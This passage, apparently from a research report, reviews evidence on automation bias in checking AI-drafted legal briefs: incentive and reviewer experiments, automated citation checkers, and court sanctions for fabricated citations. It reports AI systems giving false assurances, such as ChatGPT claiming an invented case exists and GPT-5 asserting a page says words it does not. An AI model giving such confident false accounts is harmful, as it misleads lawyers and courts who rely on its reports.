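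The effect of accountability may also depend on who will ask the questions. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which concluded that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before they decide and do not know their audience. Someone who knows the audience can prepare the answer it wants to hear. For example, if the managing partner is proud of the firm's new drafting software, an employee can comfortably say, "I relied on the software."

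A simpler explanation for the success of the error warnings is that readers learn from them that there are mistakes to find. In the lawyer's inequality, a warning raises the estimated chance of an error, *q*. Reminding readers that they will be blamed for missed errors raises only the penalty, *S*, which has little effect on someone who believes that the brief is clean.

This cannot be the full explanation, though, because the students in the baseline study believed that the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time and still obeyed it. The more effective training did more than give an error rate. It described a mistake the students were likely to make, which was following an instruction when a gauge showed something else, and told them how to avoid it. Skitka did not test the description and the advice separately, so either could have made the training more effective.

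### Paying people to be right

Money is easier to vary than a sense of responsibility, and recent experiments have used it in place of sanctions. In the largest of these with a single task, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people reviewed suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports, a task similar to checking a citation against its source. Some participants could earn a bonus for good performance, but the bonus had no consistent effect.

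Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. This fits the economic model, since finding a mistake meant more work. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured a week earlier in what looked like a separate survey. Sceptics detected errors more reliably than people who favoured automation. Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so a firm that made its lawyers more sceptical would not necessarily catch more errors.

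A penalty for mistakes comes closer to a sanction. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) describe five experiments in which they asked 3,132 participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They picked questions that their language model almost always got wrong, and participants could decline to answer any question. In the second study, with 812 people, some gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

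Participants who could ask the AI answered correctly 10% of the time without these stakes and 17% of the time with them. Those with stakes also asked for advice a little less often, on average 4.93 times in six questions instead of 5.44. Even with money at risk, people with access to the AI declined to answer only 2% of the questions, compared with 21% for people without it. In the next study, which had 843 participants, those with stakes saw a reminder of them before every question. The share of declined questions rose to 8% for people with the AI, compared with 41% for people without it.

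The participants took the penalty into account, but they badly overestimated how often they were right. At these stakes, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more likely right than wrong. Those who had both the AI and the stakes reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, and someone who is right 73.5% of the time gains about 4.7 cents per question by answering. These participants were right 17% of the time and lost about six cents per question.

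The film questions also left participants with little to check. They could trust the advice, rely on their memory or decline. Reasoning puzzles test checking better because a person can work out the answer. In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) used seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. They secretly instructed ChatGPT to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others, with a short justification for each answer. In their first study, which tested 359 people in a laboratory, those who consulted ChatGPT when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time. People without the AI solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while people with it solved 31.5% of those it got wrong.

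In a third study, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for every correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This more than doubled the rate at which people who consulted the AI rejected its wrong answers, from 20.0% to 42.3%. It is the largest effect of an incentive in any of these experiments, but the feedback may explain part of it. Participants who followed ChatGPT and immediately learned that the answer was wrong were in effect warned about errors, as in the successful intervention by Kupfer and colleagues. Everyone who was offered the money also got the feedback, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

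The table compares the share of correct answers in the two sets of experiments.

| Experiment | Wrong AI advice available, no incentive | Wrong AI advice available, incentive | No AI, incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues, stakes explained once | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues, reminder before every question | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Shaw and Nave, bonus and feedback | 30.7% | 45.5% | 64.2% |

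In every row, people with an incentive and a misleading AI did worse than people with an incentive and no AI. Shaw and Nave's bonus and feedback also raised scores on puzzles without AI, from 42.4% to 64.2%, a larger rise than on puzzles with wrong advice. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from people trying harder in general. Wrong advice lowered scores by 18.7 percentage points with the bonus and feedback, compared with 11.7 points without them.

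These sums are very small compared with a court's sanction, and a penalty of several thousand dollars might work where 10 cents did not. That would be hard to test, because an ethics board is unlikely to let researchers fine participants that much. Feedback is easier to copy, but a law firm rarely learns immediately whether a citation was right. The planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose would help, because the firm would already know the right answer and could give the lawyer feedback the same day.

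### Professionals who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested doctors who had the kind of training that firms are now advised to offer. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and were free to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant mistakes into the suggestions for the other.

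About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT. Even after twenty hours of training, those whose suggestions contained errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those given correct suggestions. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor had taken it. The comparison also somewhat overstates the harm from the errors, because part of the gap comes from the help that correct advice gave the other group. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects.

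Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The two groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that measured accuracy only on those cases could hardly tell which radiologists would do better when the suggestions were wrong.

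*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a smaller difference in education. When an AI's label for a tutoring decision was wrong, experienced tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and people from an online recruitment platform were wrong 75.5% of the time. The students in the early flight experiments were also novices, and novices have more room to improve when someone makes them accountable. But they may lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake, even if the threat of a penalty makes them look for one.

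*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* tested whether seeing a model's reasoning helps physicians catch its errors. The physicians answered once alone, again after seeing the model's answer, and a third time after seeing how the model had reached it. When the model's answer was misleading, the physicians' second answers often failed to improve or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not reduce this effect. The estimates are extremely imprecise, with a confidence interval for the main odds ratio that runs from about 6 to almost 6,000, so they support the direction of the effect but give little indication of its size.

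None of these trials compared professionals who were made accountable for checking with others who were not. They measure how much professional judgement catches, so a firm would still have to guess how much a named duty adds. One recent experiment comes close to the lawyer's task because it required doctors to check the sources. For *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues built CORA, an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and gave a final answer. The errors were CORA's own, not planted ones.

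With CORA's help, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question found at least one supporting source, compared with 65.8% when they did not.

In 48 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random. Physicians already inclined to believe CORA may have read its sources more generously, although the instructions asked them to keep the two judgements separate.

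Under either explanation, these doctors had done what a verification duty requires. They had looked at the sources and recorded a judgement on each, and in 15 of the 23 cases they then gave up a correct answer. Similarly, a lawyer checking a misrepresented authority can open the decision, find a passage that seems to fit, and sign the brief in good conscience with the error still in it.

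## Experiments with second reviewers, workflow changes and automated checkers

The usual argument for a second reviewer is that a colleague who opened the same decision might notice that the passage does not fit after all. An experiment in Skitka's NASA report tested this argument.

### Two people with the same aid

The flight experiment with 144 students also varied their training. Forty-eight flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and map, and worked through multiplication problems that stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid.

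On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did not do significantly better than individuals on either measure, and the "Verify" prompt made no significant difference. Only the training about omission and commission errors helped, and it reduced only commission errors.

An experiment of this size can miss a small benefit, but it would probably have detected the benefit people expect from a second observer. If a student working alone misses 1.85 of six events, or 31%, two students who watch independently should both miss only about 10%, or 0.57 of six. The spread of the scores implies a margin of about 0.7 errors either way when comparing pairs with individuals, so the experiment would almost certainly have detected a drop from 1.85 to 0.57.

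The pairs fell short of this because they were not independent. Both students watched the same screen and used the same aid, so when the aid gave no alert, neither was prompted to look at the gauges. When it gave a wrong instruction, both received it at the same moment. The co-pilot also had sums to do, and noticing an error helped only if the co-pilot spoke up. A second lawyer is in much the same position if the brief comes with a citation software report showing no problems, because the report gives both lawyers the same reason not to open the decisions.

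### Working less because someone else is checking

Adding a second reviewer can also fail to help because each person does less. Psychologists call this social loafing, and Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured it in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants, nearly all students, supervised a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes while doing two other tasks. The automation made 144 diagnoses, and participants could accept each one or open the raw data behind it. One group worked alone, while the other believed that the person at the next workstation was monitoring the same process and that only their joint result counted.

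People who worked alone fully checked an average of 112 diagnoses, while people with a partner checked 85 each. Together, the two partners covered 125, not significantly more than one person alone. Most of the pairs' advantage came early in the session. Over time, people working alone checked slightly more and people with partners slightly less.

Judging roughly from these averages, the loss came from reduced effort. People working alone skipped 22% of the diagnoses. If two partners had each skipped diagnoses at random at that rate, together they would have covered about 137. At the higher rate partners showed, they would have covered about 119 if they had skipped at random. They actually covered 125, so there is no sign that partners tended to skip the same diagnoses.

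In a blind double check, the second reviewer does not see the first one's verdict and so cannot copy it. But people in this experiment did less simply because they knew about the other checker, even though they could not see each other's screens, were not supposed to talk, and would not have heard about an error that their partner found. Cymek and colleagues cite a 2004 calculation by Sagan which suggests that the problem grows with team size. If sharing the work makes each person about 15% less reliable, teams of two or three still do better than one person, but larger teams eventually do worse.

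Making people individually responsible can keep them from checking less when they have a partner. In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), some participants with a partner expected only the team to be evaluated, while others expected feedback on their own performance. Those who expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined result was no better than one person's. Those who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, so adding a second person helped.

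This is the clearest experimental case of a structural control that needs an individual duty to work. A firm that adds a second reader should record what each reader checked and found, and tell both readers that it is doing so. If the record shows only that "the team" approved the brief, the firm may be paying for a second lawyer without getting a more careful check. The experimental sessions lasted about an hour or less and the participants' careers were not at stake, so the size of the effect in a law firm is uncertain.

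Scientific peer review shows what can happen when several people could check something but nobody is assigned to do it. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the company GPTZero audited the 4,841 papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference on AI and found fabricated citations in 53, all of which had passed peer review. Reviewers mainly judge the research, so each may have assumed that checking the references was someone else's job.

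### Changing what reviewers see

Another approach is to keep one reviewer and redesign the screen. Besides warnings about errors, the recruiting experiment by Kupfer and colleagues tested how far the dashboard should condense its information. Some of the 93 participants saw a single percentage score for each applicant, while others saw three ratings, for education, abilities and personality. The researchers had planted three errors among the ten applicants for each job, and participants could find them only by opening an applicant's detailed profile.

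People with the three ratings spent longer on the opening screen than people with the single score, 181 seconds compared with 106 in the first task. They did not open more profiles or spend significantly more time on them, and they did not choose better applicants. In the first task, they averaged 4.28 correct choices out of five, compared with 4.17 for people with the single score. Kupfer and colleagues nevertheless recommend less condensed data to reduce automation bias. Their results support only the narrower conclusion that people take longer to read a screen with more on it.

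The same data weaken the case for warnings. Participants who read that the system could make errors looked at more of the evidence, but the number of suitable applicants they selected was not significantly higher than in the group given general information. Most participants chose at least four of the five correctly, which left little room for improvement. Even so, a firm that measures its lawyers' diligence by the number of decisions they open can't assume that a higher number means fewer mistakes.

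*AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five studies with 731 participants in which explanations of an AI's answer reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. This suggests that citation software should make the source easy to inspect, for example by opening the cited decision at the right paragraph next to the sentence in the brief. Adding a paragraph on why the citation is sound gives the lawyer more to check.

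### Asking for a judgement first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. The reviewer may have to record a judgement before the answer appears, or explain why the answer could be wrong. Buçinca and colleagues tested several such designs in 2021. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people in those tests who had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong relied on the AI less than people who received ordinary explanations. The designs that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome, which is a practical problem in a firm where staff can bypass a tedious step.

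Later results are less consistent. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs did not reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking. These may be exactly the people a firm would want such a design to help.

Answering before seeing a language model's advice may not fully protect people from its errors. The doctors who used the dermatology assistant CORA answered every question before they saw its advice, and many still gave up a correct answer when a source seemed to support the wrong one. The experiment had no group that saw the advice first, so answering first may still have helped somewhat.

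*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies of overreliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions with one right answer. A lawyer checking a long brief would have to judge each citation separately. The lawyer could read each cited case and write down what it establishes before looking at the sentence that cites it. This would avoid reading the case in search of a passage that fits, but it could take longer than writing the brief without AI. A firm might reserve the method for the few cases on which the argument depends.

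### Specialised legal research tools

A firm can also replace the tool that produces the draft. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, two large legal publishers, sell AI research tools that retrieve documents from a legal database before writing an answer. *Hallucination-Free* (2025) reports the first preregistered test of these tools, in which the researchers fixed their methods before collecting the data. The tools made things up less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, but each still did so at least 17% of the time, although vendors of such tools have promoted retrieval as a way of "eliminating" invented information.

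The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it dates from 2024 and the products have changed since. The episode still shows why a firm should test a vendor's accuracy figure. Stanford HAI, which helped to run the study, observed that the vendors had not offered hard evidence for their claims or precisely defined a hallucination. *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* (Stanford HAI, 2026) still described calls for more information about how likely and how severe legal AI errors are. A firm can run its own small test on old briefs whose mistakes it already knows.

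A database does not help if the model does not use it. *NitiBench+* gave models a search tool for Thai law and found that the rate of invented sections depended on whether the model searched. A workflow can require a search for every citation instead of leaving that choice to the model.

### Princeton's test of automated checkers

Automated checkers are the structural control with the most detailed evidence. To test them, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite (Legal Phantom Citation), a collection of 1,300 short legal texts. A thousand are excerpts from briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before chatbots were in common use. The researchers planted errors in half of these. The other 300 are language models' statements about what a case decided, taken from an earlier study, and only 42 of them are correct. The researchers tested the checkers on 390 of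 the texts.

GPT-5 worked as an agent, taking a series of actions and choosing each one based on the result of the last. It could look up a citation in CourtListener, a free database of American court decisions, open a decision, search its text, or search the web. After each action, it updated a written record of which citations seemed correct, which seemed wrong and which were still unresolved. It could take up to 30 steps for each excerpt. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors without these tools and 84.4% with them.

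The earlier version of the results, *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection*, reported overall recall of 82.8%. The current version also includes Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, running Opus 4.8. Precision in the last row is the share of a checker's flags that pointed to a real error.

| Error | GPT-5, earlier version | GPT-5, current version | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
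| Non-existent case | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Name mismatch | 97.1% | 100% | 83.8% |
| Misquotation | 82.6% | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| Misrepresented content | 84.0% | 83.2% | 66.4% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| All errors (recall) | 82.8% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| Precision | 47.6% | 40.8% | 76.1% |

Of the two agents, GPT-5 found more errors, but well over half of its flags were wrong. About three quarters of Claude Code's flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. Which is better depends on whether a firm has people to check the flags.

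In 36.7% of its misses, GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit before it had verified the citation, often after repeating a search that had already failed. A higher step limit would probably raise recall. The agents also found more than ten slips that lawyers had made in the original briefs. One brief quoted "jurisdiction over all" civil proceedings where the decision has "jurisdiction of all". A checker of this kind is therefore also useful for documents written without AI.

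The planted errors differ somewhat from natural ones. The non-existent cases refer to series of law reports that do not exist, which makes them easier to spot than an invented case in a real series. But the misquotations replace only one or two words with synonyms, so they are probably harder to find than a sentence a chatbot has made up entirely. The texts are also short, typically with two citations each, whereas the longest brief the researchers collected had more than a thousand.

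### Wrong pages

In their shorter account of the work, Liu and colleagues attributed the low score for wrong page numbers, 18.2%, to page numbers missing from free databases and not to the model's ability. An agent can retrieve the right decision and still be unable to tell where page 514 begins. In the current version, about a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 sometimes got around this by finding another document on the web that quoted the passage and gave its page number.

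A later study, *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma 2026), suggests that access is only part of the explanation. Verma gave 14 model configurations from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the text of the cited page, so they didn't have to search for it. The test used real citations from court opinions and briefs, and Verma either replaced the cited case with an unrelated one or changed only the page. The models caught 93–100% of the wrong cases, but only 37–61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs.

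In one example, the original sentence quoted a decision on when a company's cautious wording protects it from a fraud claim. The substituted page discussed competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something about context, but the words it attributed to the page were not there. Verma found that GPT-5 gave a similar false assurance for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. A lawyer who read the explanation without opening the page would trust the citation more than before.

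The models seem to accept a page if it is on the right topic, or at least from the right dispute. Verma therefore tried stricter instructions, which told them to look for the quoted words and not to accept a citation just because the subject matched. In court opinions, GPT-5's recall for wrong pages rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the share of valid citations it flagged also rose, from 11.6% to 16.9%. GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, reached 82.6% recall but flagged 64.2% of the valid citations. High recall alone does not make a checker useful, because flagging every citation would give perfect recall.

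Ordinary software could catch some of these errors. Most of the wrong-page examples contained a direct quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the page. A plain text search would have caught these, although it would also flag legitimate quotations that contain brackets or omissions. The search requires access to the page's text. With that access, a simple program can check the quotation, and the model can judge what the passage means.

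Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time, so a few of the pages labeled wrong may support the claim, and the models' true recall may be somewhat higher. Verma did not test how many wrong pages a human reviewer would catch, so the results do not show whether the software does better or worse than a lawyer. All the models in both studies predate the strongest ones of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

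### False alarms

A lawyer who believes a false alarm may delete a sound precedent from a brief. Some false alarms arise when a real case is missing from the database. CourtListener returned nothing for about a tenth of the citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected. The test set included 132 such citations, all valid. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged about 11%. The better agents looked for other evidence before deciding, such as a later court document that cites the same case.

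Academic publishing has had the same problem on a larger scale. According to *HALLMARK*, the organisers of ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, used an automated reference checker and rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, but also reported a significant rate of false positives. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examined references in AI survey papers that an automated audit had labelled as phantoms. Only 5.1% were entirely invented, while 78.5% were real papers whose details were garbled when software extracted the text from a PDF.

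*Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) introduces CiteTracer, a checker that flagged 796 of 807 citations from papers that ICLR had rejected. The organisers had already identified these citations as fabricated, so the high recall shows that CiteTracer recognises known fabrications, but not how often it would wrongly flag an honest author's citations or how many fabrications the organisers had overlooked.

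One way to reduce false accusations of fabrication is to allow a third verdict, "unverifiable". *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) checked 40,840 citations produced by language models and used this verdict when CourtListener could not match a legal citation. Across all subjects, 35.4% of the citations were classed as unverifiable. The label is more accurate than a false alarm, but someone still has to resolve each case, perhaps with a subscription to a commercial database.

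### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose a brief has 40 citations and ten are wrong, two for each type of error. The table uses the recall rates from the current version of the Princeton test. It assumes that a plain database lookup catches every non-existent case and name mismatch, and that a tenth of the valid citations are missing from the database.

| | In the brief | Plain lookup | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
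|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent cases found | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Name mismatches found | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Misquotations found | 2 | 0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Misrepresentations found | 2 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Wrong pages found | 2 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| All errors found | 10 | 4 | 8.6 | 6.4 |
| False alarms on the 30 valid citations | – | 3 | about 12 | about 2 |

The false alarm rates for the two agents are estimates based on their precision. About 25 of every 100 citations in the Princeton collection are wrong, and GPT-5 finds 21 of these. With a precision of 40.8%, it must also raise about 30 false alarms, or 0.4 for each of the 75 valid citations. The same calculation for Claude Code gives 0.06 per valid citation. A citation can receive more than one flag because the agents judge the reference, the quotation and the claim separately.

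With GPT-5, the lawyer checks about 21 flags and finds eight or nine real errors. One or two errors remain among the unflagged citations, most likely a wrong page or a misrepresented authority. Claude Code produces only about eight flags, most of them correct, but misses three or four errors. The plain lookup costs almost nothing but misses six errors.

The comparison changes when the draft is better. Suppose that only one of the 40 citations is wrong, and that it is a misrepresented authority. GPT-5 has an 83% chance of finding it but will also raise about 16 false alarms, so only about one in 20 of its flags is right. Claude Code has a 66% chance of finding the error, and about one in five of its flags is right. A smaller share of the same agent's flags is right on a better draft because there are more valid citations to flag by mistake and fewer errors to find.

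After a few such briefs, a lawyer may start to dismiss flags without opening the decisions, and so miss the one real error the software found. A firm can delay this by choosing the agent with fewer false alarms or by using a second agent to confirm each flag. The second agent helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes, for instance because it has access to a different database. Either choice may lower recall. It is therefore safer to have someone read the few authorities that could decide the case, whether or not the software has flagged them.

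## Court sanctions on individual lawyers and whether they deter

Since 2023, judges have often fined lawyers thousands of dollars for citing cases that AI invented. Their opinions are the nearest thing to a field trial of an individual verification duty. They show in detail how lawyers come to sign briefs they have not checked, but it is much harder to tell whether the penalties make other lawyers check.

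### How a signature creates liability

Federal judges in the United States can punish lawyers for filing unchecked briefs under several powers, which differ in how serious the misconduct must be and what the judge can order. Three judges explain these powers in opinions about invented citations. Castel, a trial judge in New York, wrote *Mata v. Avianca*. Elrod (2026) and Bush (2026), who sit on federal appeals courts in the South and Midwest, wrote *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* and *Whiting v. City of Athens*, respectively.

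Under Rule 11, which applies in trial courts, a lawyer who presents a paper certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe its legal positions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. An invented decision is not existing law. The duty continues after the lawyer signs, because presenting a paper includes "later advocating" it, so a lawyer who keeps relying on a case after learning it is fake breaks the rule again.

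If the opposing side asks for a Rule 11 sanction, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. If the lawyer does neither, the court can impose a sanction for unreasonable conduct. If the judge raises the matter unprompted, the lawyer has no such grace period, but the appeals court that covers New York requires bad faith. A New York lawyer who was careless but honest may therefore escape a Rule 11 sanction, though if the opposing side asked for it, the lawyer must correct or withdraw the paper in time.

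Courts also have inherent power, which comes from being a court rather than from a written rule. Rule 38 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure lets judges order payment for a frivolous appeal even if nobody meant it to be frivolous. Bush distinguishes an appeal that no argument could have won from one that the lawyers argued frivolously. An appeal with some merit can still be argued frivolously if its brief relies on invented cases, and Bush adds that even one fake case can justify a sanction.

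| Power | What the court must find | What it can order |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11, at the opponent's request | Unreasonable conduct, not corrected within 21 days | Whatever is enough to deter a repeat, such as a reprimand, training, a fine or the opponent's legal fees |
| Rule 11, on the judge's initiative | Bad faith (in New York's federal courts) | The same, except the opponent's fees |
| Inherent power | Bad faith or wilful abuse of the court's processes | Fines, fees, contempt, disqualification or suspension |
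| Appellate Rule 38 | A frivolous appeal, intended or not | The opponent's fees and up to double costs |
| Appellate Rule 46(c) | Conduct unbecoming a lawyer, or breach of a court rule | Professional discipline, including fines |

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury that he blamed on a metal serving cart. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it was filed too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Steven Schwartz, who had practised only in state courts, researched and wrote the response. He could not appear in the federal court hearing the case, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the response under penalty of perjury.

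Their firm had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two big commercial databases, and its subscription to a third service gave limited access to federal cases. Schwartz used ChatGPT, which he thought was a "super search engine". He asked it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing, then asked for cases that supported the argument, and ChatGPT made them up. LoDuca read the draft for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, and Castel found no evidence that he had asked Schwartz about the research.

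The lawyers later admitted that six of the decisions did not exist. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a reference to a real series of law reports and the names of three real appeals judges. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The decision refers to a lawsuit over one man's death, then describes a different man who lost his seat on an overbooked flight. It also cites other decisions that do not exist. Castel said that reading the opening passages alone would have exposed the decision as fake.

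In March 2023, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel could not find several of the cases either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies. LoDuca got a delay by claiming to be on vacation, but Schwartz was the one who was away. LoDuca then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had prepared, with excerpts of the fake decisions attached. The affidavit omitted the fact that Schwartz had already looked for the full *Varghese* decision and failed to find it.

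Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. He first said this answer had misled him, and later said it had confirmed his growing doubts. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith. The question was worthless as a check, whatever Schwartz's reason for asking, because the answer came from the same source as the error.

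In June 2023, Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly, and ordered them to send letters to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, Schwartz by avoiding confirming what he had strong reason to suspect, and LoDuca by signing without making any inquiry. Castel wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

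The penalty was small because Rule 11 limits sanctions to what deterrence requires. Both lawyers had already suffered heavy publicity, expressed sincere remorse and had no disciplinary record, so Castel thought they were unlikely to repeat the misconduct. Their firm had also expanded its database subscription and arranged training on AI. Avianca's lawyers had not asked to be reimbursed for their fees.

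LoDuca had a duty to verify the brief throughout, but it never led him to check a case. Two of the firm's lawyers were nominally on the brief, but LoDuca simply adopted Schwartz's work. The first real check came from opposing counsel, whose client would benefit if the citations were false. A larger penalty might not have helped, because Schwartz testified, "I just never thought it could be made up." If that was true when the brief was filed, he had no reason to fear a fine of any size. The wider database subscription, by contrast, removed one of the reasons for asking ChatGPT.

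### Penalties in 2026

Some later penalties have been far larger, but they have not risen steadily. In February 2026, Elrod and two colleagues fined a lawyer $2,500, half the amount in *Mata*, for a reply brief with 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. Most of the cited cases were real, so a database lookup would have found them without revealing the errors. In one, the court had affirmed a sanction that the brief said it had reversed. Elrod observed that AI errors now often take this form, which is harder to spot than an invented case.

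The lawyer first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the case summaries in the databases she named and found none of the quotations. She admitted using AI only when they asked her directly, and Elrod wrote that a franker answer would probably have earned a lighter sanction. In June 2025, another federal judge had found that the lawyer acted recklessly in a different case and warned that similar conduct would probably cost her money. She filed the faulty reply brief about three months later.

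Bush and two colleagues went much further in March 2026, after finding more than two dozen fake citations and misrepresentations in briefs from two Tennessee lawyers. When the court ordered the lawyers to say who had written the briefs and how they had checked the citations, they replied that the order was void and amounted to harassment. The court made each lawyer pay $15,000, and made them together pay the other side's reasonable legal fees for three appeals, plus double costs.

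The only fixed amount in the opinion is $30,000, and it gives no overall total because the city's side still had to submit its bills. *Whiting* is not strictly an AI case, since the court never found that the lawyers had used AI (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, 2026). Bush said the fines were that large because the misconduct ran through three cases and smaller fines had "plainly been inadequate". Other courts had dismissed cases or disqualified lawyers for similar conduct, as in *Johnson v. Dunn*.

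The largest penalty on US lawyers arose from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. Three briefs contained 15 non-existent cases and eight fabricated quotations. The defendants pointed out the first two fake cases in April 2025, but the plaintiffs' next brief contained six more, according to *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), an analysis of the orders by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer then filed amended briefs that removed the fake cases but kept the legal claims they had supported. Judge Mark Clarke called this an attempted cover-up.

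Clarke priced the errors with a schedule from the Oregon Court of Appeals, which charges $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation:

15 × $500 + 8 × $1,000 = $15,500.

He added $94,704.38 for the defendants' legal fees, which brought the total to $110,204.38. He worried about relying on set penalties alone, because "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", and a lawyer might decide that a chatbot's help was worth $500 per fake case. Legal fees are harder to predict, and they made up 86% of the total.

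Clarke also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good. He found that the lead plaintiff shared the blame, citing unrebutted evidence that she had probably drafted the briefs herself with AI. ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors* quotes him calling the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume". By June 2026 the lead lawyer had not paid the $15,500, and in July he told the court that he had never used AI. Even a large penalty will not deter lawyers much if they expect to avoid paying it.

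| Case | Date | Money | Conduct that weighed against the lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | June 2023 | $5,000, shared with the firm | False statements after the court asked for the cases |
| *Couvrette* | December 2025 and March 2026 | $110,204.38 between two lawyers | Attempted cover-up by the lead lawyer |
| *Fletcher* | February 2026 | $2,500 | Evasive answers about AI |
| *Whiting* | March 2026 | $15,000 each, plus fees and double costs | Defiance of the court's questions, earlier discipline |

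Most penalties are far below the Oregon figure. In a database of AI citation cases, Vaquill (2026) found dollar amounts for 158 US entries involving lawyers, with a median of $3,000. If a check costs $200, as in the earlier example, a $3,000 penalty makes checking worthwhile only if more than about 15% of briefs contain an error.

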